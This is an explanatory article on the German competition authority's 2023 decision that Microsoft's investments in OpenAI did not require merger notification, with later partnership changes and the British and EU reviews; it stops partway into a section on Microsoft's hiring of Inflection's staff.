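# The Bundeskartellamt's 2023 review of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

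## What did the authority examine, and when must a deal be notified in Germany?

On 15 November 2023 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's national competition authority, announced that Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did not have to be notified under German merger control. It found that Microsoft had gained enough influence over OpenAI by 2019, or by 2021 at the latest, for the two to count as linked under the law. But it also found that OpenAI had no substantial activity in Germany until 2023, and it saw no sign that the link had deepened in the meantime.

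The Bundeskartellamt ruled only on jurisdiction. Its announcement, *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, contains no verdict on whether the partnership harms competition, because the authority can examine that question in merger control only for deals that are subject to the regime. According to a law-firm note on LexBlog, the authority conducted the review without announcing it publicly. The Bundeskartellamt's *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023) dates the decision to 23 September, about seven weeks before publication.

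### Notifying, waiting, and the risk of guessing wrong

The Bundeskartellamt (Federal Cartel Office), based in Bonn, enforces the German Competition Act (GWB), which covers cartels, abuse of market power and mergers. It reviews certain deals before the companies carry them out and can prohibit those that would significantly impede competition, for instance by creating a dominant firm. The great majority of notified deals pass without an in-depth review. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Obligation to notify a merger and key aspects of merger control*, companies notified 804 mergers in 2023, and the authority concluded six in-depth reviews that year.

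Sections 39 to 41 GWB set out the procedure, and the University of Cologne's *Kartellrecht* (2023) reproduces them as they stood in November 2023. Companies must notify a concentration (the statutory term for a merger, which covers much more than takeovers) before they complete it, and then wait while the authority reviews it. The authority has one month from a complete notification to open an in-depth review. If it doesn't open one in that time, it can no longer prohibit the deal. An in-depth review must normally end within five months of the notification, or the deal counts as cleared.

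Companies must work out for themselves whether their deal has to be notified, according to the *Leitfaden Transaktionswert-Schwellen für die Anmeldepflicht von Zusammenschlussvorhaben* (2022), joint guidance from the Bundeskartellamt and the Austrian competition authority, the Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde. If in doubt, they can talk to officials informally or file as a precaution. If they decide they need not notify and go ahead, the Bundeskartellamt can still check afterwards whether they were right, as it did in the Microsoft review.

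Failing to notify a deal is not itself punishable, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2023* (2023), a practitioners' guide whose German chapter comes from the law firm Linklaters. But the authority can punish completing a notifiable deal before clearance, with fines of up to 10% of the group's turnover in the preceding year and up to €1 million for individuals. In practice the fines have been far smaller, usually €200,000 to €400,000. The record, as of mid-2023, was €4.5 million in 2008.

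That is a small sum for a company of Microsoft's size, and the other consequences matter more. Contracts that breach the ban on early completion are void. The authority can also open proceedings to undo the deal. These proceedings have no deadline, and the authority applies the same competition test as in an ordinary review. If the deal fails that test, the companies must dissolve it unless the federal economics minister permits it or they can remove the harm another way.

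### The link between the companies

A duty to notify arises only if a deal passes two tests together. It must be a concentration under Section 37 GWB, and the companies or the deal must be large enough under Section 35. Section 37 covers four kinds of transaction:

- buying all or a substantial part of another company's assets;
- acquiring control of another company, or of part of it;
- acquiring shares that bring the buyer to 25% or 50% of the capital or the voting rights;
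- any other link through which one company can exercise a material competitive influence on another.

Control means the lasting ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, in particular over its strategic decisions. Material competitive influence is a much weaker test. According to Chambers, it is met if the investor can affect the target's commercial policy and so the way it competes. The authority decides this case by case, looking at the size of any shareholding together with what practitioners call "plus factors": voting and veto rights, board seats, personal ties, options to buy more shares, information rights, and separate agreements with the target. Plus factors need not be binding, as long as they give the investor lasting influence in practice. The investor does not have to use its influence, because the statute refers to influence that it *can* exercise.

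Chambers presents the rule mainly as covering shareholdings below 25%, but the statutory wording, "any other link", sets no minimum shareholding. The rule could therefore apply to a partnership based more on money, contracts and technology than on shares.

Under Section 37(2), if two companies already have a concentration between them, a further step counts as a new concentration, and so can require notification, only if it substantially strengthens the existing link. An investor that acquired its influence early can therefore put in more money later without triggering a review, as long as its position stays much the same.

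EU merger law has no equivalent of the fourth category. It requires control, so the European Commission does not treat a deal without control as a merger, however large the investment. Stolton (2024) reported in *Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* that the Commission examined the same partnership but decided against a formal investigation because Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The Commission, not the Bundeskartellamt, examines the largest mergers (as a rule of thumb, those where the companies' combined turnover exceeds €5 billion), but national authorities remain responsible for links without control, whatever the size of the companies.

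### The size of the deal

The ordinary threshold, in Section 35(1) GWB, depends on turnover in the last financial year, counted across whole corporate groups. In 2023, the companies involved needed a combined worldwide turnover of more than €500 million, with more than €50 million in Germany for one of them and more than €17.5 million in Germany for another. Microsoft meets the first two conditions on its own, so whether its investment in a company meets the threshold depends on that company's German turnover.

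Turnover is a poor guide to a young technology company's importance in a market. Sauermann and Pape note that before 2017 the German regime relied on it to measure market position, competitive strength and a deal's local connection. A company with a free app can have millions of German users but almost no turnover, and so score close to zero on all three. The standard example in the German debate was Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which had very little turnover but sold for an enormous price. The Bundeskartellamt's *Joint guidance on new transaction value threshold* (2018) states that turnover criteria "sometimes failed to cover important mergers, especially in the digital economy".

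The German legislature closed the gap in June 2017 by adding a transaction value threshold, Section 35(1a) GWB. The idea is that the price reveals what the turnover conceals. When a buyer pays a great deal for a company that sells almost nothing, the joint guidance explains, the price is often a sign of an innovative business with large competitive potential. The worry is that a market leader buys such a company early, absorbs it, and changes its business or closes it down before it can become a rival. The threshold has four conditions, all of which must hold:

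1. The companies involved had a combined worldwide turnover of more than €500 million in the last financial year.
2. One of them had a German turnover of more than €50 million, while neither the target nor any other company involved had more than €17.5 million.
3. The value of the consideration, roughly the purchase price, exceeds €400 million.
4. The target has substantial operations in Germany.

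The figures in the second condition used to be lower. In 2017 they were €25 million and €5 million, and the 10th amendment to the GWB raised them in January 2021, which is why the authorities had to revise their paper, as the Bundeskartellamt's *Guidance on Transaction Value Thresholds* records. The change shifted some targets from one test to the other. A company with €10 million of German turnover met the target's part of the ordinary test in 2019. Since 2021 a buyer of the same company has to notify only if the deal is worth more than €400 million and the company's German operations are substantial. (A draft law of June 2026 would raise the turnover figures again, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).)

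The €400 million threshold was a judgement call. In the explanatory notes to its November 2016 amendment bill, the government admitted that it could not forecast how many extra deals the new rule would cover, because companies had never had to report prices. In the published figures it used instead, most known purchase prices in Germany were below €100 million, and only one start-up takeover in 2015 had cost more than €350 million. The Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, had suggested €500 million, which the government thought too high. The comparable American threshold was then about €275 million.

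The consideration includes everything of monetary value the seller receives from the buyer in connection with the deal, plus any debts the buyer takes over. Later payments that depend on the target's performance count too. Shares the buyer already holds do not count, so each new purchase is normally valued separately. However, under the joint guidance, purchases that stem from a single decision or depend on one another count together, and Section 38(5) GWB treats certain repeated purchases between the same parties within two years as one deal, dated to the last purchase.

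All this fits a purchase of shares from an existing owner better than an investment of new money in the target, where it is not obvious who the "seller" is. The two authorities faced the same question with newly founded joint ventures and left it open.

### What counts as substantial operations

The fourth condition is meant to exclude takeovers of companies that operate only abroad. The government's notes cite the international principle that a state should review a merger only if the merger has a sufficient local connection. An investment in the billions would probably meet the price condition, so whether it must be notified then depends on how much the target does in Germany.

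The legislature deliberately set no number for how much activity in Germany is enough. The joint guidance locates a company's activity where its customers are, and measures digital services in units the industry uses, such as monthly active users. Free services can count. In the authorities' main example, one million users in Germany are enough when a global group buys a free or nearly free messaging app. Turnover is still the measure in mature industries where it reflects a company's real position, so a maker of special engines with German sales of €2 million does not qualify, even if the buyer pays more than €400 million. Research counts only if its results can be brought to market, probably in Germany too, and if either the research or concrete preparations for market entry take place in Germany.

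The operations in Germany must already exist. An early ministerial draft would have covered "present or expected" activity there, but the statute does not include those words, and the guidance concludes from this that future activity is not enough. The date for the assessment is less clear, because the government's notes refer to the moment of notification and the joint guidance refers to the moment of completion. A deal that was never notified has only a completion date.

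Expected sales can determine whether a company's existing activity in Germany counts as substantial or marginal, but they cannot replace that activity. One of the guidance's examples is a newly approved medicine that has earned about €1 million in Germany in its first months. The buyer expects it to earn €10 million a year. The authorities would treat the present operations as substantial, because sales so soon after launch understate the product's potential, and the expected sales are evidence of that potential.

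### The partnership up to January 2023

According to the Bundeskartellamt, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 as part of a wider partnership that already gave it access to OpenAI's technology. The two companies deepened the partnership in 2021. In January 2023, Microsoft decided on a further "multi-billion dollar investment", and the companies also developed their contracts further. The authority's announcement does not give a total, a percentage or a list of Microsoft's rights. The British competition authority, the CMA, examined the partnership at greater length. In its 2025 decision, it called the relationship "complex" and wrote that the terms had evolved as Microsoft invested more.

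The familiar total of $13 billion, which Stolton uses, is a press figure. According to LexBlog's note, OpenAI's systems run on a supercomputer based on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, so Microsoft was OpenAI's supplier as well as its investor. The same note puts Microsoft's stake at 49%, which most likely describes a share of profits rather than ownership. OpenAI was at the time a non-profit that controlled a company whose investors could earn only capped returns, and Microsoft told reporters in December 2023 that it owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of its profits.

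An ordinary 49% shareholding would have been a concentration under the 25% rule, without any assessment of influence. The Bundeskartellamt instead relied on material competitive influence, the weakest connection between companies that counts as a concentration under Section 37. It dated that influence to 2019 or 2021, before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI.

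## Why did the authority find no duty to notify?

The Bundeskartellamt found no duty to notify because Microsoft had gained its influence over OpenAI before OpenAI had substantial operations in Germany. A later step would have required notification only if it created a new concentration, and the authority found none that did.

According to the law firm SZA's *Wichtige Entwicklungen im deutschen Kartellrecht im 2. Halbjahr 2023* (2024), case B6-34/23 began after news reports in early 2023 of a $10 billion investment, which prompted the authority to send the companies requests for information. In its activity report for 2023 and 2024, the Bundeskartellamt (2025) counted 36 deals that might have met the transaction value threshold. Companies notified 24 of them, most of the rest were informal enquiries, and the authority took up only a few on its own initiative, including this one.

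The press release of 15 November does not mention the decision date of 23 September or explain the delay. The decision can cover only what had happened by 23 September.

### Influence before business

The Bundeskartellamt first considered whether there was a concentration between Microsoft and OpenAI. It "assumes" that there was, from 2019 or at the latest from 2021. In support, the press release cites only Microsoft's $1 billion investment and a wider partnership that gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology. It mentions no board seat, veto or shareholding. SZA places Microsoft's influence over OpenAI under the fourth category of Section 37, "any other link", so the authority presumably inferred that influence from the money and the contracts together.

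The authority did not choose between 2019 and 2021, and it had no need to. OpenAI lacked substantial operations in Germany in both years, so the answer was the same. Microsoft and OpenAI also had little reason to contest the point, since the outcome was in their favour, and a court was never likely to test it. (The British authority also dated Microsoft's influence to 2019, as Sandle and M reported for Reuters in March 2025.)

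The early date helped Microsoft. If the authority had concluded that Microsoft gained its influence only in January 2023, that month's investment would have been the first concentration between the companies. The investment was worth billions, and OpenAI was at least close to having a substantial German business, so Microsoft might well have needed clearance, which it had not sought, before completing the deal.

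The low German standard for influence is meant to catch links that a control test would miss, but it can also let a deal with a young company escape review. This happens because an investment can meet the standard before the company has any business in Germany.

### The three dates

The table shows how the main conditions apply to each date. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferences from the published facts, and the rest follow the Bundeskartellamt's account.

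| Step | New concentration? | Worth more than €400 million? | Substantial operations in Germany? | Duty to notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: $1 billion and access to technology | Yes, unless influence came only in 2021 | Yes* | No | No |
| 2021: deeper partnership | Yes, if influence came only then; otherwise only if the link became substantially stronger* | Unknown | No | No |
| January 2023: multi-billion investment and revised contracts | No, because the existing link had not deepened | Yes* | Yes at some point in 2023; unclear for January* | No |

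In 2019 the investment was worth roughly €900 million, more than twice the threshold. (The activity report gives the sum as one billion euros instead of dollars, apparently by mistake, but the difference would not change the result.) The deal did not meet the test for notification, solely because OpenAI's operations in Germany were not substantial enough. The same was true of the 2021 investment, so its value did not affect the result.

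Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in January 2023 was more than twenty times the transaction value threshold, and SZA treats that threshold as met that year. The ordinary turnover threshold depends on the last financial year, which was 2022. OpenAI almost certainly did not meet it, because ChatGPT had been available for only about a month by the end of that year and was free. Only the transaction value threshold could therefore realistically have created a duty to notify.

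The €400 million threshold applies only to concentrations, and a payment does not become a concentration by exceeding it. If Microsoft already had its influence over OpenAI and the new investment did not substantially strengthen it, there was no new concentration and so no duty to notify, whether the investment was $1 billion or $100 billion.

OpenAI's later growth in Germany could not create a duty to notify either. The authority assesses a target's German operations as of the date of the concentration, and German law has no rule that makes an old link notifiable because the target's business has since grown. Because the authority found substantial operations only from 2023, it had to look for a new step that strengthened Microsoft's link to OpenAI.

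### Had the link really stayed the same?

The Bundeskartellamt writes that it took "a close look" at how the contractual and economic terms had developed recently. It concludes in one sentence that a closer link "could not be assumed", and it published no figures or contract terms for 2023 that would let an outsider check this.

There is a reasonable case for the conclusion. Section 37(2) GWB concerns the link between the companies, and an investor can put in far more money without gaining any new influence over the company. The clearest example of a stronger link is a move from influence to control, and nothing in the press release suggests that this happened. Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's technology from 2019, so the 2023 contracts may have extended an arrangement that was already central to the partnership.

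The case against the authority's conclusion starts from its own reasoning. If it inferred Microsoft's influence in 2019 from money and contracts, then about ten times the money and new contracts in 2023 should at least raise the question of whether that influence grew. A company that depends on one investor for its funding and computing power has good reason to consider that investor's wishes, especially as the sums grow. The press release describes the contractual changes only as "in the interests of both companies", so it is unclear what Microsoft got.

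The legal test also differs from the press release's wording in two ways. The statute requires a *substantial* strengthening, so the companies could have moved somewhat closer in 2023 without a duty to notify. But Section 37(2) also treats a further concentration between linked companies as a concentration *unless* it does not substantially strengthen the link. Read literally, this favors notification in case of doubt, whereas the authority's sentence suggests the opposite. The difference may just be loose drafting. The authority has to investigate the facts itself, so the default matters only if the evidence is unclear.

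The authority's conclusion is plausible, but readers have to take it on trust because they lack three facts that would largely settle the question: whether Microsoft gained veto or board rights in January 2023, whether OpenAI became more tightly bound to Microsoft's cloud, and whether Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were extended or became more exclusive.

### When did OpenAI's German business become substantial?

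According to the press release, OpenAI's activities in Germany "were not substantial until 2023". SZA links the change to the broad rollout of ChatGPT that year, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in its note on LexBlog, also considers ChatGPT the likely cause. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about two months before Microsoft decided on its investment, so it matters in which month OpenAI's German activities became substantial.

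If OpenAI's operations became substantial only in, say, the spring of 2023, the January investment did not meet that condition either, and there was no duty to notify even if the authority was wrong about the link. If the operations were already substantial in January, the result depends entirely on the finding that the link had not deepened.

Two examples in the joint guidance point towards the earlier date. One million users are enough for a free messaging app. That is about one in every 84 people in Germany, which is not a high threshold for a free product that spread as quickly as ChatGPT. ChatGPT in January 2023 also resembled the guidance's example of a newly approved medicine, whose expected growth counted because it had only just gone on sale.

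The date of completion may be later still. According to the press release, Microsoft "decided" on the investment in January, but the release does not give the dates when the money was paid or the new contracts took effect. In a later case, the authority assessed the start-up Inflection's German operations as of completion, when Microsoft took over its staff (Bundeskartellamt, *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024). If the same approach applied here, any delay between decision and completion would have moved the test further into 2023, when ChatGPT had more German users.

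The authority also had reason to be cautious, because a Düsseldorf court had recently taken a strict view of the same condition in the Meta/Kustomer case. It may not have wanted to base a decision on two months of a free product. It published no user or revenue figures for Germany, so outsiders cannot determine the date. Still, it went on to examine the 2023 terms, which suggests it did not think it could safely rely on a lack of German business for that year. Its conclusion therefore rests mainly on the finding about the link.

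Section 38(5) GWB might have connected the earlier and later steps, because it dates certain repeated purchases within two years to the last of them. The Bundeskartellamt pays attention to this period. In a 2023 newspaper case, it could not combine two purchases because the buyer had notified the second shortly after the two years ended. Microsoft and OpenAI deepened their partnership in 2021 and the next investment came in January 2023, so the gap could have been less than two years. If the influence dated from 2021 and the rule applied, the whole concentration would have been dated to 2023.

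The rule probably did not apply, because the legislature wrote it for a buyer who acquires a business from a seller in parts, and investing new money in an entire company is a different kind of transaction. The rule would also be of little help if Microsoft already had its influence in 2019. The press release does not discuss the point.

### What the decision left open

The authority ruled only on jurisdiction, so it did not define a market, calculate market shares or ask whether Microsoft could use OpenAI's models to shut out rivals. A finding of no duty to notify therefore differs from a clearance, which follows only after the authority has had the chance to examine a deal's effects.

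The Bundeskartellamt also pointed out that the cooperation remained subject to the ban on anti-competitive agreements. The ban covers agreements between independent companies but generally not arrangements within a corporate group, because a parent and the subsidiary it controls count as one company. The authority did not consider Microsoft and OpenAI affiliated in this sense.

Material competitive influence is enough for a concentration, but it falls short of the control that makes two companies one group. Merger control was therefore relevant to Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, while the ban on anticompetitive agreements still applied to their contracts.

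In principle, the authority could therefore have examined individual terms of the partnership. Terms that can raise concerns under the ban include exclusive cloud supply, limits on whom OpenAI could license its models to, and exchanges of sensitive information between two companies selling AI services to the same customers. The authority did not accuse the companies of any of these in its press release. The ban has no notification procedure like the one for mergers. Companies assess their own agreements, and the authority can step in later if it finds a restriction of competition that the law does not exempt.

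The ban on anticompetitive agreements is a narrower safeguard than merger control. In a merger review, the authority can assess how an investment as a whole will change a market before the companies carry it out. Under the ban, it has to identify an agreement or coordinated practice that restricts competition, and an investor's influence is not in itself a breach.

### Mundt's warning and the lawyers' response

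In the announcement, Andreas Mundt, the president of the Bundeskartellamt, called AI a key technology that could stimulate competition but also carried the risk of "the large internet companies further consolidating their positions of power". He wanted the authority to watch closely how far the major companies get involved in young AI firms, and said it would have to look at the case again if Microsoft increased its influence over OpenAI.

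His warnings became stronger over the next two years. In a mid-2024 Bundeskartellamt statement, he spoke of "a great risk" that digital markets would become even more concentrated, with power growing at various stages of the value chain, "from chips to front end". When he presented the 2023/24 activity report, he called AI "an accelerant of the first order", according to Börsen-Zeitung's *AI as an accelerant for market concentration*. He argued that large technology companies had so far acted as gatekeepers to their ecosystems, and that AI could leave consumers with closed ecosystems that have no gate at all.

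According to the activity report, start-ups have produced promising models and brought some competition into markets that a few large companies dominate. But those companies already hold much of what a start-up needs, including chips, cloud services and data, and a start-up that depends on them for all of these may struggle to compete. The Bundeskartellamt adds that German merger control does not cover every investment or cooperation of this kind, and gives Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. In its separate decision on Microsoft's market position under Section 19a, the Bundeskartellamt (2024) cited OpenAI as one of the suppliers whose models Microsoft can build into its own products.

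Competition lawyers mostly read the decision as a statement about jurisdiction. Cleary Gottlieb's lawyers wrote on LexBlog that the Bundeskartellamt seemed to be the first national authority to declare the partnership outside merger control. They did not expect the decision to end the matter, since OpenAI now had significant activities in Germany and Microsoft seemed likely to increase its involvement. SZA repeated the authority's caveat that the decision did not settle whether the cooperation was lawful under the general competition rules.

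Wiese and Urban (2024), two lawyers at Hogan Lovells, argued in *KI ruft Wettbewerbshüter auf den Plan* that partnerships between large technology companies and AI start-ups mostly escape merger control because they usually do not amount to a notifiable concentration, and that authorities were probably unhappy about this. That is a fair account of EU law, under which an investment that confers no control falls outside merger review. It fits the German case less well, because the Bundeskartellamt did find a concentration and the difficulty was when it had occurred.

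In its opinion on the Bundeskartellamt's activity report, the German government named Microsoft/OpenAI as one of the cases that show gaps in the transaction value threshold. That is right for the 2019 and 2021 investments, which fell outside merger control only because OpenAI lacked substantial operations in Germany. But a looser threshold would not have made the January 2023 investment notifiable, because on the authority's reasoning it did not strengthen the existing link between the companies.

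## Did the Altman crisis or later changes to the partnership reopen the question?

As far as is publicly known, the Bundeskartellamt has not reopened the case. The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI showed how much leverage Microsoft had but probably gave it little lasting additional leverage, and most of the contract changes since then have loosened the partnership. The October 2025 recapitalization is a stronger reason to reopen the case, because it may have given Microsoft a shareholding above 25% for the first time.

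On 15 November 2023, the Bundeskartellamt said it would have to re-examine the duty to notify if Microsoft increased its influence over OpenAI. It said this two days before OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, so it was not responding to the crisis.

The authority has said little about OpenAI since. When it designated Microsoft under Section 19a in September 2024, the Bundeskartellamt mentioned the partnership but only referred readers to the 2023 press release. According to *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier* (Nicolas, 2026), its annual report for 2025/26 names proceedings against Amazon, Apple, Google, Temu and Vodafone as its central topics. The authority could still have reviewed the partnership again without announcing it, since it did not announce the first review until it was over.

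### The crisis of November 2023

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes the crisis in detail, based partly on internal documents from both companies. OpenAI's board did not consult Microsoft and gave it less than an hour's notice before announcing Altman's dismissal on 17 November. On 19 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research lab. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and on 21 November Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any of them. That evening, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would be replaced.

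Ten civil society groups, led by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, thought the Altman crisis met the German condition for a new examination. Their *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024) argued that Microsoft's pressure and job offers had effectively forced OpenAI's board to back down, and that the distance between the companies was a fiction. It concluded that Microsoft "had or has acquired" decisive influence over OpenAI.

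German law treats these two possibilities differently. If Microsoft acquired decisive influence during the crisis, that was a new step after the decision, and the authority would have had to examine the partnership again. If Microsoft already had that influence, the crisis was evidence that the authority had underestimated the link in September. That would be a reason to revisit the January 2023 investment, but it would not be the kind of increase in influence Mundt had described.

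The CMA's evidence supports neither version very well. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, personally helped negotiate Altman's return (Fortune, 2024), but the CMA found that Microsoft had dealt mainly with Altman and other OpenAI executives and had very little direct contact with the board. Altman relayed proposals for the new board to Microsoft, whose role in choosing it was not decisive. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but the staff organized the petition, and their threat to leave was at least as important.

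A company that controlled OpenAI would presumably have known that the board was about to dismiss its chief executive. Microsoft had leverage in the following days because hundreds of employees were ready to leave at once and Microsoft could employ them all. The test under German law is whether influence is lasting, and this situation ended when Altman returned.

The Bundeskartellamt could have reached a different conclusion if OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft. In a later case, the Bundeskartellamt (2024) treated Microsoft's hiring of the start-up Inflection's workforce, together with rights to use its technology, as a de facto takeover. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so hiring most of OpenAI's staff would have looked similar, but on a far larger scale.

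### The observer seat

In December 2023, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which it gave up in July 2024. The observer couldn't block decisions but could learn a lot, and ICCL objected that Microsoft would see a competitor's confidential plans. Information rights count as a plus factor, so the seat did strengthen Microsoft's position, but probably not substantially, because the partnership agreements already provided for regular contact between senior people at both companies.

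Microsoft had also once held a stronger right. The CMA found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a full director to the non-profit's board, although it never did so. The 2023 agreements did not include this right. Such a right counts under the German test even if it is never used.

Microsoft gained no board rights with its $10 billion investment in January 2023 and lost the one it had. Its voting rights covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. This answers one of the questions that the Bundeskartellamt's press release left open. The CMA also looked at the investment at the time, after Microsoft sent it a briefing note on 1 February 2023. The CMA decided not to investigate because Microsoft had probably had its influence since July 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that. These details make the German finding for January 2023 more convincing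 than the press release alone does.

Apart from Microsoft's formal rights, the CMA also saw cases in which the company used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. Some of the evidence was from before the 2023 agreements. The published decision omits the details at the companies' request, so it's hard to tell whether this informal influence was growing.

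### Looser contracts, with one exception

The companies have revised their contracts three times since 2025. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. It kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only for what Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on infrastructure for OpenAI. Microsoft remained the exclusive host for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their software.

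OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure at the same time, but the CMA concluded that the changes reduced OpenAI's overall reliance on Microsoft. Changes that weaken the link between two companies can't create a new concentration. OpenAI had also become less dependent by raising $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and by arranging a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks.

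The agreement of 28 October 2025 is the exception because it loosened some ties between the companies and strengthened others. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft jointly announced that the right of first refusal would end and that OpenAI could develop some products with other companies. But Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run through 2032, whereas the 2023 agreement was due to end in 2030. These rights also cover models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Microsoft's licence had previously excluded technology related to AGI. OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

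One could argue from these terms alone that the link had become stronger. The longer licence and wider coverage gave Microsoft more secure access to the partnership's core technology. The purchase commitment is more ambiguous, since Microsoft would also depend on a customer that large. The contract probably made OpenAI freer in its day-to-day business but extended Microsoft's claim on its technology, and it isn't obvious how a German official would weigh these two effects.

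The revision of 27 April 2026 weakened the argument. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could offer all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, but the total is now capped, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products normally appear there first.

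The two companies are still closely tied. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI. Because the partnership's terms are now looser, tightening them again would look like a bigger change than it would have in 2023. If Microsoft regained exclusive rights in 2028, for example, the authority would compare them with the non-exclusive licence of 2026.

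### A shareholding above 25%

Alongside the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI's commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Microsoft's investment became a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%.

In Germany, reaching 25% of a company's capital or votes counts as a concentration whether or not it brings influence. If the recapitalization exchanged Microsoft's capped claim on profits for ordinary shares, Microsoft may have reached that threshold the day the change took effect, even though the companies described its percentage as falling.

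OpenAI's size would no longer have kept the deal out of merger control. Its worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion, according to the CMA, and Germany needed to account for only a little over half a percent of that to exceed the ordinary turnover threshold of €17.5 million. OpenAI almost certainly exceeded it, so the transaction value threshold and the dispute about substantial operations would not have mattered.

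There are three reasons why the recapitalization may still not have required notification:

- **Microsoft's shares may not be ordinary ones.** The 27% is an "as-converted diluted" figure, which counts convertible securities and similar rights as if their holders had already turned them into shares. The German rule concerns capital and votes, and Microsoft's present share of either could be higher or lower. Microsoft also reports that its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership interest.
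- **It may have held 25% already.** If the 49% stake in LexBlog's note counted as capital, a reduction to 27% was not an acquisition. But the authority's reliance on influence in 2023 suggests otherwise.
- **The link may not have become substantially stronger.** Because the two companies were already linked, even a new shareholding above 25% would count only if it substantially strengthened that link. New voting rights would point towards notification, but the companies' statement does not mention any.

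No German filing or official statement on the stake has become public. This is weak evidence that no filing was made, since few notified deals attract attention. It remains unclear whether Microsoft had to notify the Bundeskartellamt of the recapitalization, and whether it did.

Microsoft's stake has since fallen further, to approximately 25% according to its 2026 annual report, so it could be slightly above or below the 25% threshold. A decline does not require notification. But if the stake has dropped below 25%, a later purchase that took it back above that level could raise the same question again.

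### The British and EU reviews

The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return. British law distinguishes three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and a controlling interest. The CMA can investigate when a company reaches any of these levels or moves to a higher one. Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence since 2019, so the main question was whether it had since gained de facto control.

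The acknowledgement did Microsoft little harm, because the CMA had chosen not to investigate in 2019, when OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK, and by 2023 it was too late to review that step. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024, while preparing to restructure, it made a further submission about Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft used its potential leverage. OpenAI had an interest in looser terms by then, which is a reason for some caution about its later evidence, but the CMA also relied on internal documents from both companies.

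The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing power, and that this had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also found new investors, obtained computing power elsewhere and made a deal with Apple, although Microsoft seems to have been content with the Apple deal. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy.

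The CMA assessed the partnership "in its current form" and gave particular weight to changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, the latest of which was only weeks old. Its decision is therefore better evidence about the partnership in early 2025 than in late 2023, when OpenAI had fewer alternatives.

The European Commission published much less. It concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, at least for the time being, and Oxford Law Blogs (2024) noted that little was known about how it reached that view. EU merger review requires control, so the Commission had no reason to decide whether Microsoft had a weaker form of influence. Its conclusion therefore does not contradict the German or British finding that Microsoft had such influence.

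The three authorities described broadly the same relationship, and none found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The CMA and the Bundeskartellamt, which could also consider weaker influence, both traced it to the early years of the partnership. The legal grounds for closing the cases differed because the Commission needed to find control, the CMA needed to find a move to a higher level of control, and the Bundeskartellamt needed to find a new or substantially stronger link at a time when OpenAI had enough business in Germany.

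The British result therefore doesn't settle the German question. The CMA treats material influence as a range, and an investor can move from the bottom to the top of it without reaching the next level of control. In Germany, such a move could be a substantial strengthening and so require notification. But if Microsoft did move up, it most likely did so before 2024, while OpenAI still depended on it for nearly all its computing power and much of its money. The strengthening would then be more likely to have come from the January 2023 agreements than from the crisis or most of the later contracts.

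## Could German law reach such a deal, or Microsoft's conduct, today?

German merger control could probably reach a deal like Microsoft's with OpenAI today if the start-up already had more than a marginal business in Germany, but it still can't reach an investment in a start-up with no business there. A bill before the German parliament would narrow that gap, although it probably wouldn't have covered Microsoft's first investment in 2019. The Bundeskartellamt has had stronger powers over Microsoft's conduct since September 2024, but as far as is publicly known, it hasn't used them.

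### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all the employees of Inflection AI, an American start-up founded in 2022 and known for its chatbot Pi. The companies also agreed terms on financing and on Microsoft's use of Inflection's intellectual property. Lawyers call this an "acqui-hire" because the buyer obtains a company's people and know-how without buying the company.

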